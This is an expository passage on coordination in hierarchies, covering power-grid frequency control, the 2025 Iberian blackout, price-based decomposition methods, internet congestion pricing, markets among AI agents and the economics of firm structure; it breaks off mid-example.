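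Their theory starts with an overall problem, such as running a whole grid well, and a local problem for each lower unit. Solving the local problems does not normally solve the overall one, because each unit neglects its effects on the others and the goals often conflict. The coordinator therefore chooses a parameter β that alters each unit's goal, or its assumptions about the other units, and the units then solve the altered problems themselves.

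The coordinator also needs its own problem to tell whether it has chosen a good β. Mesarović, Macko and Takahara's "law of consistency" requires that whenever the units' solutions solve this problem, they also solve the overall problem. The easiest way to satisfy the law is to give the coordinator the overall problem, but that would make the lower units redundant, as a full model at the top would have done for Findeisen's reservoirs. The difficult part of the design is finding a much simpler problem that still satisfies the law.

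Under the droop rule, a generator's output depends on the frequency and on a target output P*. The secondary controller changes P* but not the rule, so if the frequency drops a second later, the generator raises its output without waiting for a new target.

The controllers' own problem of bringing each ACE to zero also satisfies the law of consistency. If every area's ACE is zero, their sum is zero too. One area's export is another's import, so the differences between actual and scheduled exports cancel in the sum, leaving f − 50 multiplied by the sum of all the K values. This can be zero only if the frequency is exactly 50 Hz, and each area's exports must then match its schedule as well. The controllers can therefore restore the whole grid together, although each needs only one number, its own area's ACE.

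The Warsaw paper gives two general methods for finding β. In *interaction prediction*, the coordinator forecasts what will pass between the units, such as a flow of 400 MW from B to A. Each unit makes its best plan based on that forecast, and the coordinator revises the forecast until the plans would produce the predicted flow. In *interaction balance*, each unit chooses its own preferred flow, and the coordinator adjusts the units' costs, for instance through a price, until the chosen flows match those that would occur.

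A match does not always solve the overall problem. In one of the paper's theorems, interaction balance works if the overall cost always rises when any one unit's adjusted cost rises and the others stay the same. The targets of the drivers who left "sorry we missed you" cards would have failed this condition. Even where the condition holds, there may be no value of β that produces a match. The paper gives separate conditions for such a value to exist.

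### Secondary control without a centre

A *microgrid* is a small local network, such as a group of buildings with solar panels and batteries, that can run while disconnected from the main grid. Its power sources usually feed it through *inverters*, which turn direct current into alternating current. Droop control makes the inverters share the load in proportion to their size but leaves the frequency slightly wrong. If each inverter then corrects the frequency independently, all of them stop correcting once the frequency is right, even if one is close to its limit and another is nearly idle.

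Simpson-Porco, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Synchronization and Power Sharing for Droop-Controlled Inverters in Islanded Microgrids*, solved this problem without a central controller. Each inverter i keeps a correction p_i and exchanges messages with its neighbours:

D_i x_i = P_i* − p_i − P_i

k_i dp_i/dt = D_i x_i − Σ_j c_ij (p_i/D_i − p_j/D_j)

Here x_i is the frequency deviation at inverter i, P_i* is its target output, and P_i is its actual output. D_i grows with the inverter's size, and k_i sets how quickly the inverter corrects the deviation. The weight c_ij is positive if inverters i and j exchange messages and zero if they do not.

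The term D_i x_i in the second equation keeps changing the correction while the frequency is wrong. The sum pulls each inverter's correction, relative to the inverter's size, towards those of its neighbours. The corrections stop changing only when the frequency is right and every inverter bears the same share relative to its size.

Simpson-Porco and colleagues simulated two inverters, rated at 2 and 3 kilowatts, on a 60 Hz microgrid whose load switched between 2.5 and 5 kilowatts. The inverters' proper shares are 1 and 1.5 kilowatts at the smaller load, and 2 and 3 at the larger. At the smaller load, droop control alone would have left the frequency about 0.04 Hz too high. Under the new controller, the frequency spiked briefly but returned quickly to 60 Hz after each load change.

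They also proved that the method is stable without any timescale separation between droop and secondary control. This is consistent with the turbine model, because their inverters respond instantly, so T is zero and any positive τ is enough for stability. A designer could not assume the same result for a grid of slow steam turbines.

The proof also requires that messages travel both ways and can reach every inverter through some chain of neighbours. The power lines must form no loops and must be mainly inductive, meaning that the magnetic effects of the current outweigh the lines' resistance. Even then, the proof guarantees a return to normal only if the disturbance is small enough. Simpson-Porco and colleagues left voltage control largely unanalysed, though *Secondary Frequency and Voltage Control of Islanded Microgrids via Distributed Averaging* (2015) later covered both frequency and voltage.

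The system still needs central design without a central controller because, as Simpson-Porco and colleagues point out, someone who knows the size of every inverter has to choose the values of D_i. The inverters also need communication links, which droop control does not. If those links broke and split the inverters into two groups, the inverters would still restore the frequency, but the load might no longer be shared fairly between the groups. An inverter that sent false values would pull its neighbours away from the right settings.

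This method and the area control error (ACE) also serve different goals. If A and B used the distributed method, with D in the ratio 3,000 to 2,000, the frequency would return to 50 Hz, but B would keep supplying 400 of the missing 1,000 MW. That split is fair when the batteries all belong to one building's owner. Two countries that pay for their own power stations would probably prefer the ACE, which returns the whole burden to the area where the failure occurred.

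### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* reports that full restoration took about twelve hours in Portugal and almost sixteen in Spain. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators that succeeded UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected one after another (ENTSO-E, 2026).

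The trouble began with voltage, although the frequency also collapsed in the end. Voltage differs from place to place, while frequency is practically the same across a grid, so a surplus of power in one region cannot simply correct a bad voltage in another. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, and the voltage rises unless nearby equipment absorbs it.

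ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's media briefing, reports that the voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. When oscillations followed, the Spanish and French operators damped them using an agreed procedure, which also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Operators had to manually switch Spain's shunt reactors, the large coils that are its main devices for absorbing surplus reactive power. They had disconnected some of these during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest.

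In Granada, 355 MW of generation disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces one second after that. By 12:33:19 the frequency was falling and the Iberian Peninsula had lost synchronization with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, protective equipment had cut all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

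These three losses add up to 2,010 MW, less than the 3,000 MW that UCTE had designed droop control to withstand. The true shortage was larger because small rooftop solar units also disconnected, but rising voltage, rather than the shortage, explains why the failures continued. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection left more of it on the grid, which raised the voltage and caused further disconnections.

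A fast local response to voltage might have interrupted this loop, as droop control does for frequency, but Spain had very little of it. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not react to voltage. When they reduced their output, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high. The rules did not specify how quickly conventional power stations should respond, and a station that absorbed too little reactive power paid no penalty.

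The generators' protective switches added to the problem. Each one protects its own plant by disconnecting it when the voltage is too high, and many had settings that did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid. The margin was thin in any case, because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network and, according to Bayern Innovativ, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a Spanish government committee found that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the limit.

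Automatic equipment cut off customers as the frequency fell, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when power is short, but it also lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, both of which raise the voltage.

Heavy spinning machines have inertia, which slows any change in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's finding that even with much more inertia, the peninsula would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. This counters the view of some commentators, who blamed the blackout on a lack of such machines.

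The blackout is therefore weak evidence against the three layers of control, which were built to manage frequency rather than voltage. It is better evidence about how quickly control has to act. Spain's operators were controlling voltage partly by hand, and the collapse took 24 seconds from the first of the three big losses to the loss of the last lines abroad. A clearer view of the whole grid would have helped them only if they could act on it in time. The panel recommended closer coordination and data exchange between operators, as well as generators that respond to voltage on their own. According to Balkan Green Energy News, the Spanish solar industry claims that solar plants could already do this but that regulations had not allowed it.

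## Sharing a limited resource through prices

A coordinator that uses a price to achieve interaction balance can find the best plan for a whole group by learning only how much of the resource each member requests at the current price. It does not need to see the problems that the members are solving.

Suppose two districts of the parcel company share its one sorting machine, which runs for eight hours a night. x hours on the machine are worth 10x − x²/2 pounds to the northern district, and y hours are worth 6y − y²/2 pounds to the southern one, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If hours were free, the north would take ten and the south six, twice the total available. The dispatcher wants the split with the highest combined value, but each district's supervisor is the only one who knows its formula.

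### Splitting the problem with a price

The joint problem is to maximise

(10x − x²/2) + (6y − y²/2), with x + y ≤ 8

The eight-hour limit is the only link between the districts. *Dual decomposition* replaces it with a charge of λ pounds an hour. Subtracting the charge for any hours above eight gives what mathematicians call the Lagrangian:

L = (10x − x²/2) + (6y − y²/2) − λ(x + y − 8)

The same terms in a different order are

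L = (10x − x²/2 − λx) + (6y − y²/2 − λy) + 8λ

Now the first bracket contains only x and the second only y, so each supervisor can maximise one bracket without knowing the other. The north asks for x = 10 − λ hours and the south for y = 6 − λ, or for none if the price is too high. Together they ask for 16 − 2λ hours, which equals eight when λ = 4. The north then gets six hours and the south two, for a combined value of £52. Splitting the night equally or giving all of it to the north would produce only £48.

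No other split of the eight hours is worth more. At £4 an hour, each supervisor has picked the number of hours with the highest value after the charge. Together, their hours are worth £52 and the charge is £32, which leaves £20. Any other split would leave at most £20 after the charge. The charge for eight hours or fewer is at most £32, so any other split within that limit is worth at most £52.

This proof shows that if a price makes the requests add up exactly to the limit, the resulting plan is the best one, whatever the shape of the formulas. The shape does affect whether such a price exists, and some problems have none.

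The £4 is the machine's *shadow price*, the value to the whole system of one more unit of a shared resource. With nine hours available, the price would fall to £3.50 and the combined value would rise by £3.75. The dispatcher therefore knows roughly how much overtime on the machine is worth, still without having seen either formula. (Economic dispatch in a simple electricity grid follows the same principle, since power stations that are free to adjust should all run at the same marginal cost.)

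### Finding the right price

The dispatcher can't calculate λ = 4 directly, but can announce a price, add up the requests and correct the price:

new λ = λ + α (x + y − 8)

The *step size* α determines how strongly the price reacts to excess demand. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University add that the price must never become negative. With α = 0.25 and a starting price of zero, the rounds go like this:

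| Round | Price | North asks for | South asks for | Excess over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

The error halves every time. Putting the total demand of 16 − 2λ into the rule shows why:

new λ − 4 = (1 − 2α)(λ − 4)

With α = 0.5 the factor is zero, and the price jumps from 0 to 4 in one step. Between 0.5 and 1, the price overshoots but comes back in smaller and smaller swings. At α = 1 it goes 0, 8, 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on for ever, and it doesn't settle for any larger α either. (The formula does not cover the price of 8, because the south cannot ask for fewer than zero hours.)

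The best step size depends on how strongly demand reacts to the price, which the dispatcher doesn't know. If forty districts each gave up one hour for every extra pound, α would have to be below 0.05. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) raises this problem against the common claim that prices reduce the information a coordinator needs. It argues that small steps converge very slowly, large ones never converge, and calculating the correct step is formally the same kind of problem as finding the best quantities. The dispatcher can check a price without knowing the formulas, but needs to know something about them to find the right price quickly.

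Every plan in the table also breaks the eight-hour limit. This does no harm if the supervisors only exchange requests and wait for the final price. But if the company acted on round 3, the districts would bring ten hours of work to an eight-hour machine. In *Decomposition Applications*, a set of lecture slides on sharing a network, the engineer Boyd notes that unfinished plans often exceed capacity and gives a simple repair, which is to divide every request by the overload. Here the overload is 10/8, so the districts get 5.6 and 2.4 hours. That plan is worth £51.84, so stopping early costs almost nothing. The dispatcher could also start with a price that is too high and lower it gradually, which keeps the plans within the limit but leaves the machine partly idle.

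### Sending more than a price

Prices work less well if an hour's value doesn't fall with use. Suppose instead that every hour is worth £5 to the north and £3 to the south, and that neither can use more than six. At a price below £3 both ask for six hours, and between £3 and £5 only the north does. At £3 the south is equally happy with any number from zero to six. The best plan gives it the two hours that the north leaves over, but no price gives it a reason to ask for exactly two.

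Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, handled such problems by having the coordinator remember earlier answers. The coordinator sends out prices, and each unit replies with the complete plan that is best for it at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mixture of all the plans received so far and uses it to set new prices. In the example, one third of the south's six-hour plan and two thirds of its zero-hour plan make two hours. The process ends after a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe thought it offered some rationale for decentralised decisions in firms, though the last step looks rather centralised, because the coordinator has to tell the south which mixture to carry out.

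A later method is the *alternating direction method of multipliers*, or ADMM, which dates from the 1970s. Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, brought it to the attention of people working with large datasets. It adds a penalty for straying from a target. In the original sorting example, the northern supervisor would maximise

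10x − x²/2 − λx − (ρ/2)(x − t)²

where t is the north's previous request minus half of the previous excess, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The coordinator then raises the price by ρ times the average excess per district.

Suppose ρ = 2 and each district starts with a target of four hours. The price again rises by £1 for every hour of total excess. With this step the price never settled before, but now it goes £0, £2.67, £3.56, £3.85 and approaches £4, because the penalty stops the districts from changing their requests so sharply. The division of hours takes longer to settle. In the fourth round, the districts ask for about 5.65 and 2.44 hours.

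Boyd and colleagues interpret the penalty as each agent's commitment to help clear the market, and its effect disappears as the price converges. The penalty also makes the method work in many cases where dual decomposition fails. But in the first round, when the price is zero, the north would like ten hours and must ask for six, so a supervisor who cared only about the north would have a reason to ignore the penalty.

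| Method | What the coordinator sends down | What each agent sends up | What the coordinator works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual decomposition | A price | The quantity it wants | The next price, from the excess |
| Dantzig–Wolfe | Prices | A complete plan | The best mixture of old and new plans, and new prices |
| ADMM | A price and the average excess | A quantity close to its target | The next price and the average excess |

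### Prices without a coordinator on the internet

Computers on the internet share links of limited capacity, and no dispatcher knows all of them. In 1988 Van Jacobson devised a congestion control method for TCP, the protocol that manages most data transfers. A sender raises its rate gradually while its packets arrive and cuts it sharply when some go missing. According to REF's *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study for Britain's assessment of university research, this work first led the mathematician Frank Kelly to ask whether such rules could solve one very large optimisation problem in a distributed way.

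Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that a family of similar rules lets the links collectively do the dispatcher's job. Each link has its own shadow price, which depends on how busy the link is, and each flow of data responds to the sum of the prices along its route. As Boyd notes for his version of the method, a link needs information only about the flows that cross it, and a flow needs only the prices of the links it uses.

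In a simple example, two links in a row each have a capacity of 1. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries a separate short flow. If the value of a flow is the logarithm of its rate, its rate will be 1/Λ, where Λ is the total price of the links it uses. When each link's price starts at 1, the long flow has a rate of 0.5 and each short flow has a rate of 1, so both links are overloaded by 50%. With α = 0.5, the price of each link rises to 1.25, then to 1.35, and eventually to 1.5. At that price, the long flow has a rate of 1/3 and each short flow has a rate of 2/3.

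This outcome is *proportionally fair*, which means that switching to any other possible set of rates would produce percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less. Cutting off the long flow would raise total traffic from 5/3 to 2, but its user would get nothing. A designer who chooses the logarithm is therefore compromising between total traffic and equal treatment, and the links carry out that compromise without representing it anywhere.

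To prove that the rates settle, Kelly and colleagues found a quantity that keeps improving as the rates change, much as a ball rolling downhill keeps losing height. That quantity is the network's overall objective, which no computer in the network has to calculate. Kelly (2001) remarks in *Mathematical Modelling of the Internet* that large networks respond so well to failures and changing demand that in many respects they appear to be coherent, self-regulating systems.

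The proof covers rules that resemble TCP, so it doesn't show that the internet itself reaches the optimum. It also assumes that senders obey the rules, and a computer that never slowed down could take capacity from others. Charging for use would discourage this, but it would also change the network's purpose. In an earlier paper by Kelly, summarised in ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, the network shares its capacity in proportion to what users choose to pay, so users who pay little because they are poor would get little capacity.

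### Jobs that cannot be divided

Two vans arrive at a loading bay that is free for three more hours. Each has one job that takes two hours and is worth £6, and half a job is worth nothing. The best plan is to unload one van and send the other away.

No single price produces that plan. If the price is below £3 an hour, each driver wants two hours, for a total of four, and if it is above £3, neither wants any. At exactly £3, both are indifferent, so the price doesn't determine which driver stays and which leaves. The dispatcher could charge one driver £2 an hour and the other £4, but that would amount to telling each driver what to do.

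Mixing plans doesn't help either, because the best mixture gives each van three quarters of its job, for an apparent value of £9, while the best real plan is worth £6. Tossing a coin would be enough to choose between the vans. Weitzman notes that without convexity, the technical condition that rules out all-or-nothing cases like this one, it may be impossible to find a price that supports a given output. He adds that increasing returns, which often cause the problem, are sometimes the reason an activity needed regulation in the first place.

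### Supervisors with something to hide

So far, the supervisors have answered honestly. If the sorting charge comes out of the northern district's budget, its supervisor can do better by pretending to need the machine less. With honest answers, the north gets six hours worth £42 and pays £24, a gain of £18. If its supervisor instead asks for four hours fewer at every price, the price settles at £2 and each district gets four hours. The north's hours are then worth £32 and cost £8, so its gain rises to £24. The combined value for the two districts falls from £52 to £48.

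If supervisors don't actually pay the charge, each is tempted to overstate demand instead, to get more hours. In either case the requests add up to eight hours, so the dispatcher can't tell from them that anyone has lied. The gain from understating demand shrinks when many districts share the machine, because each then has less influence on the price.

Weitzman points out that self-interested producers have an incentive to distort what they tell a planner with orders as well as with prices. He thought they could no longer hide the facts once the plan was running, provided the planner could accurately monitor output or costs. But the north's supervisor could still keep up the pretence by actually using the machine for only four hours, which the lower price makes profitable.

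### When agents cannot talk first

All these methods let agents exchange messages before they act. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a problem that has only two decisions but is very hard to solve without such an exchange.

An object starts at a random position x₀, which is 0 on average and has a standard deviation of σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and can move the object by u₁, but pays k²u₁² to do so. The second controller can move it for free and tries to bring it to 0. It sees the new position only through random noise v, which has a standard deviation of 1:

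x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + v

cost = k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

Here u₂ is the second controller's correction, based on y alone. If the second controller had access to x₀, the first would do nothing, the second would choose u₂ = x₀, and the cost would be zero.

When one controller with a perfect memory makes every decision, the best rules for problems of this type are straight-line formulas, in which doubling a reading's distance from its average doubles the response. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that straight-line rules are not always best for separate controllers, as some engineers had assumed they were. With k = 0.1 and σ = 10, the best pair of straight-line rules has an average cost of 0.99. Witsenhausen instead had the first controller push every positive starting position to +10 and every negative one to −10. Noise of about 1 hardly ever hides a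 gap of 20, so the second controller can almost always tell which of the two positions it is facing and cancel nearly all of the remaining distance. This lowers the average cost to about 0.404.

The first controller's movement both changes the position and sends a message, so the best rule for each controller depends on the other's in a complicated way. Witsenhausen found better designs with more than two target positions, but he did not know the optimum. His computer experiments suggested that there were many designs, possibly infinitely many, that small changes could not improve. Adjusting the rules step by step, as the dispatcher adjusts λ, could therefore stop at a poor design. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) also attributes the difficulty of such problems to what each controller knows and when.

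Communication between distant stations can help, but Witsenhausen argued that messages suffer from delay and noise and cost money to send, so a designer should treat the communication links as part of the system under control. He expected the difficulty to matter most in air traffic, space missions and high-speed ground transport.

### A price or an order?

Real coordinators often have to act between these extremes. They can send one message, which then applies to everyone until the next one. Weitzman asked whether that message should specify a price or a quantity.

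With perfect knowledge, a planner can set either a price or a quantity and get the same result, since every price corresponds to a quantity. Suppose the planner instead chooses the best price or quantity for the expected costs, and the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) turns out to be £4 higher than expected. Production should fall somewhat, but it doesn't fall at all if the planner ordered a fixed quantity. If the planner set a price, the producer cuts output until the marginal cost equals the price again, which may be too large a cut.

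| | Costs curve more | Benefits curve more |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in marginal cost per extra unit | £3 | £1 |
| Fall in marginal benefit per extra unit | £1 | £3 |
| Best cut in output | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Cut under a fixed price | 1.33 units | 4 units |
| Cut under a fixed order | 0 units | 0 units |
| Better instruction | Price | Order |

Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of prices over quantities is

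Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here, σ² is the variance of the error in marginal cost, C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when costs curve more sharply than benefits. The formula is an approximation for fairly small errors and leaves out practical matters such as how easily the planner can measure output. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in it because it harms both methods equally, unless benefits and costs vary together.

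Prices work well when producing slightly more or less barely changes the value of each unit. They also work better with many producers whose costs are independent, because those whose costs turn out to be low produce more and the others less, without anyone having to identify them. Ordering a set quantity is safer when missing the target would be disastrous. Weitzman's examples include a rescue that needs a certain number of flights and a specialised ball bearing whose shortage would leave a whole production line idle. The ball bearing example may help explain why, as he observed, firms almost never use internal prices to run their own divisions.

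If the districts must act on the first price they receive, the dispatcher should assign sorting hours directly, as with the ball bearings, because the machine has only eight hours to share. If the districts can submit several rounds of requests before the night begins, the dispatcher can safely use a price. Weitzman accepted that his comparison of prices and quantities would be irrelevant if planners could adjust their instructions continually and producers responded at once. The choice between a price and a quantity therefore depends partly on how often the coordinator can act.

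### Markets among AI agents

AI agents can exchange offers much faster than district supervisors, which makes repeated bidding more practical. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, expect agents to form their own economy and propose ways to design it. They think that, on the present course, this economy will be unplanned and closely connected to the human one.

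In one of their examples, two people's AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a special currency. The assistant that gave way can spend this currency later on a request that matters more to its user. Like the loading bay, the accommodation can't be divided, so both assistants or neither might accept a posted price. Bidding decides which assistant gets the booking unless the bids are equal.

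In another example, a robot offers a second robot a fee to do a nearby job. The second robot buys a summary of other robots' locations from a third agent to judge whether the fee is fair. This third agent sees the whole system, as a coordinator would, but has no authority over the robots. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, could prove how much information the seller has gathered. It would not prove that the seller summarized the information honestly, and a seller might profit from steering robots towards particular jobs.

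These designs are proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues cite more evidence of the dangers than of the benefits. They describe the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices, and warn that a crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy. A separate currency for the agents would partly insulate the two economies from each other. But no single actor controls how closely they are connected, so insulating them would require many companies and governments to cooperate.

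They also cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If that holds in large markets, some goods would go to the people with the best assistants rather than to the people who value the goods most, and the total value would fall, as it did when the north understated its needs. Fast and frequent bargaining could widen the gap.

Tomašev and colleagues hope to direct agent markets towards shared goals through "mission economies", in which incentives steer large amounts of computing power towards major social problems. A person or institution would have to choose those problems and decide how much solving each one is worth. This chooser would be a coordinator in the sense used for the sorting machine, but could also decide what counts as value.

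## How firms divide work between managers and workers

Weitzman observed that firms almost never use internal prices to run their divisions. They appoint managers instead, and economists have struggled to explain why. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, traces the difficulty to a standard result called the revelation principle. Whatever a firm achieves by delegating authority to managers, its owner could also achieve by collecting everyone's information and sending back orders, as long as the rules give people a reason to report honestly and obey. On this view, a firm needs no managers between its owner and its workers.

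The result assumes that talking, reading and thinking take no time or effort. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys theories that drop this assumption and treat a firm's structure as a response to the limits on what its members can know and attend to. These theories mostly assume that everyone in the firm wants the same thing, which makes it easier to see how managers help before considering their drawbacks.

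### Passing the hard problems up

Parcel drivers often meet the same few problems, such as a locked gate or a wrong house number, and occasionally an unusual one, such as a parcel with the wrong customs form. If a firm has forty drivers, teaching them all about customs forms would be wasteful, because each would use the knowledge perhaps once a year. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that a hierarchy is a natural solution when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. In such a hierarchy, workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the exceptions to a specialist.

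Suppose each driver meets one problem an hour and solves a share q of them, and each exception takes h hours of a supervisor's time. The supervisor can then serve

n = 1 / (h (1 − q))

drivers. If drivers solve 80% of problems and an exception takes half an hour, each driver uses up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 hours of the supervisor's time per hour, so one supervisor can serve ten. (Ten is really an upper limit. A supervisor with no idle minutes has no way to work off a queue.)

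How much the drivers should learn depends on what learning costs. Suppose that a person with knowledge z fails to solve a share e^(−z) of problems, so each further unit of knowledge helps less than the one before, and that a unit of knowledge costs c, where solving one problem is worth 1. The drivers have knowledge w and the supervisor has m. The firm chooses both to maximise its net output per person:

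[n (1 − e^(−m)) − c n w − c m] / (n + 1), where n = e^w / h

Setting the derivatives to zero gives an equation for the best span of control:

n + 1/n = 1/c − 1 − ln(ch)

With h = 0.5 and c = 0.12, the answer is almost exactly the arrangement above. Halving each cost in turn gives:

| | h | c | Drivers per supervisor | Problems that drivers solve themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.12 | 10.0 | 80% |
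| Communication costs half as much | 0.25 | 0.12 | 10.7 | 63% |
| Knowledge costs half as much | 0.5 | 0.06 | 19.1 | 90% |

When calls take less time, drivers have less discretion. The firm teaches them less because they can call the supervisor instead, and they call nearly twice as often, which uses up most of the time the supervisor saves on each call. When knowledge is easier to acquire, drivers have more discretion and the span of control almost doubles. The exact figures depend on the assumed learning curve, but they illustrate that the effect of better technology on a firm's structure depends on whether it improves communication or learning.

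A driver working alone would learn enough to solve 88% of problems, more than any driver at the starting point, but would produce about 7% less after paying for that knowledge. The gain from supervision comes from using the supervisor's expertise ten times as often.

The model also assumes that workers recognise the problems they cannot solve, which the driver carrying the insulin had no way to do.

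### Adding up the reports

Managers also have to combine information, which is slow if one person reads every report. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors with limited capacity and judged a firm's structure by how many managers it needs and how long they take to reach a decision.

Imagine that 64 depots each send in one number and the company needs the total. A manager takes a minute to read a number and add it to a running sum, so one manager needs 64 minutes. Eight managers can each add up eight numbers in the first eight minutes. Four of them then hand their sums to the other four, who need one minute to add them. Two of those four hand over in turn, then one of the last two, and the total is ready after eleven minutes. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the general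 formula for N items and P managers:

time = N/P + log₂ P

| Managers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 64 | 33 | 18 | 11 | 8 | 7 |

Adding a second manager saves 31 minutes, while the last sixteen managers together save only one. Adding more managers after that saves no time, because each manager needs at least two items to combine (Cukrowski, 1995, *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*). The log₂ P part of the delay, where P is the number of managers, remains because someone has to wait for the partial sums before adding them.

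In Radner's tree, unlike an ordinary organisation chart, everybody starts by reading raw figures, including the person at the top, and in the example the top manager has three direct subordinates of three different ranks. A flat office in which eight clerks report to one boss would take 16 minutes, because the boss is idle for the first eight minutes and then becomes the bottleneck. Radner remarked that reporting across ranks did not seem widespread, although the telephone company AT&T called it "skip-level reporting".

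Managers also make mistakes. In Schulte and Grüner's model, they look for the best of N projects by comparing them in pairs, with a fixed chance of throwing out the better one each time. With 64 projects and a 10% chance of error, their formulas imply that a lone manager finds the best project only 14% of the time, compared with 42% for the flat office and 47% for eight managers in Radner's tree. A project that the lone manager reads first has to survive 63 comparisons, but no project in the tree faces more than ten. Faster organizations also choose better here, but only because the errors are independent and all the managers are looking for the same thing. Cukrowski finds that when errors matter and managers have different objectives, the tree is not generally the best form.

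A total may be out of date even if it is computed quickly. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, studied an office that repeatedly divides a resource among many shops whose needs keep changing. For the parcel company, the resource might be spare vans and the shops might be 64 depots. If each arithmetic step takes an hour, a single central office works with figures ten hours old. Eight divisional offices with eight depots each can divide vans among their own depots using figures only seven hours old. But the centre must now wait for the divisions before it can divide the vans between them, so it works with figures fourteen hours old.

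If a depot's needs have a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, figures that are seven, ten and fourteen hours old have correlations of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.23 with current needs. Delegation therefore improves the local decisions and worsens the central one. The centre contributes less as the firm grows, and if managers cost anything, growth beyond a certain size raises the cost per shop. Van Zandt found that this size is smaller when the environment changes faster. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a later abstract on the same kind of model, adds that rapid change also makes the best hierarchy more decentralised internally, and that faster processing by managers has the opposite effect.

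### What disappears between ranks

Orders have to travel down as well. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a model in which every handover loses a fixed share of the intention behind an order. If each handover preserves 90%, four of them preserve

0.9⁴ = 0.656

or about 66%. With five subordinates to each boss, those four handovers connect the owner to 625 production workers, who produce only as much as 410 fully directed ones. A further layer would multiply the workforce by five but the useful output by only 4.5, while the wage bill would rise at least fivefold. At some point another layer must cost more than it earns, and the firm stops growing.

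A flatter firm needs fewer handovers, but each boss has less time for each subordinate. With 25 subordinates to each boss, 625 workers are only two handovers away, and 81% of the intention would survive if each handover still preserved 90%. But Williamson's extended model makes the loss grow with the square of the span. If a span of five preserves 90%, a span of 25 preserves about 7%, and after two such handovers the 625 workers would be worth about three. That figure is only illustrative. Mookherjee notes that one of Williamson's conclusions, that larger firms have narrower spans, seems to depend on this formula.

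Mookherjee's more serious complaint is that Williamson assumed the losses without explaining them. Williamson cited experiments in which a message deteriorates as people pass it along a chain, even though each person believes they have kept everything important. That fits the insulin delivery well enough, but firms can repeat an order, write it down, or ask the person at the bottom what they understood.

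Some of the loss may also be deliberate, because subordinates would rather do something else. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) found that control loss may limit the size of the firm if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but that the number of layers imposes no limit if they cannot tell. A fixed 90% is therefore better as an illustration of how small losses compound than as an estimate for any real firm.

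### The right to decide and the power to decide

Owners can also fail to get what they intend when every order arrives intact, because they don't know enough to give the right orders. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A supervisor who knows little about the options will approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes if their interests are close enough, because picking an option blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

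Suppose a driver proposes a new route. The best route for the company would save £100 a week. The route the driver likes best would save £80 on average. The supervisor finds out about the routes with probability E, and in that case imposes the best one. Otherwise the supervisor accepts the driver's proposal, if the driver has one, which happens with probability e. Ignoring the cost of the supervisor's time, the company expects to save

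100E + 80 (1 − E) e

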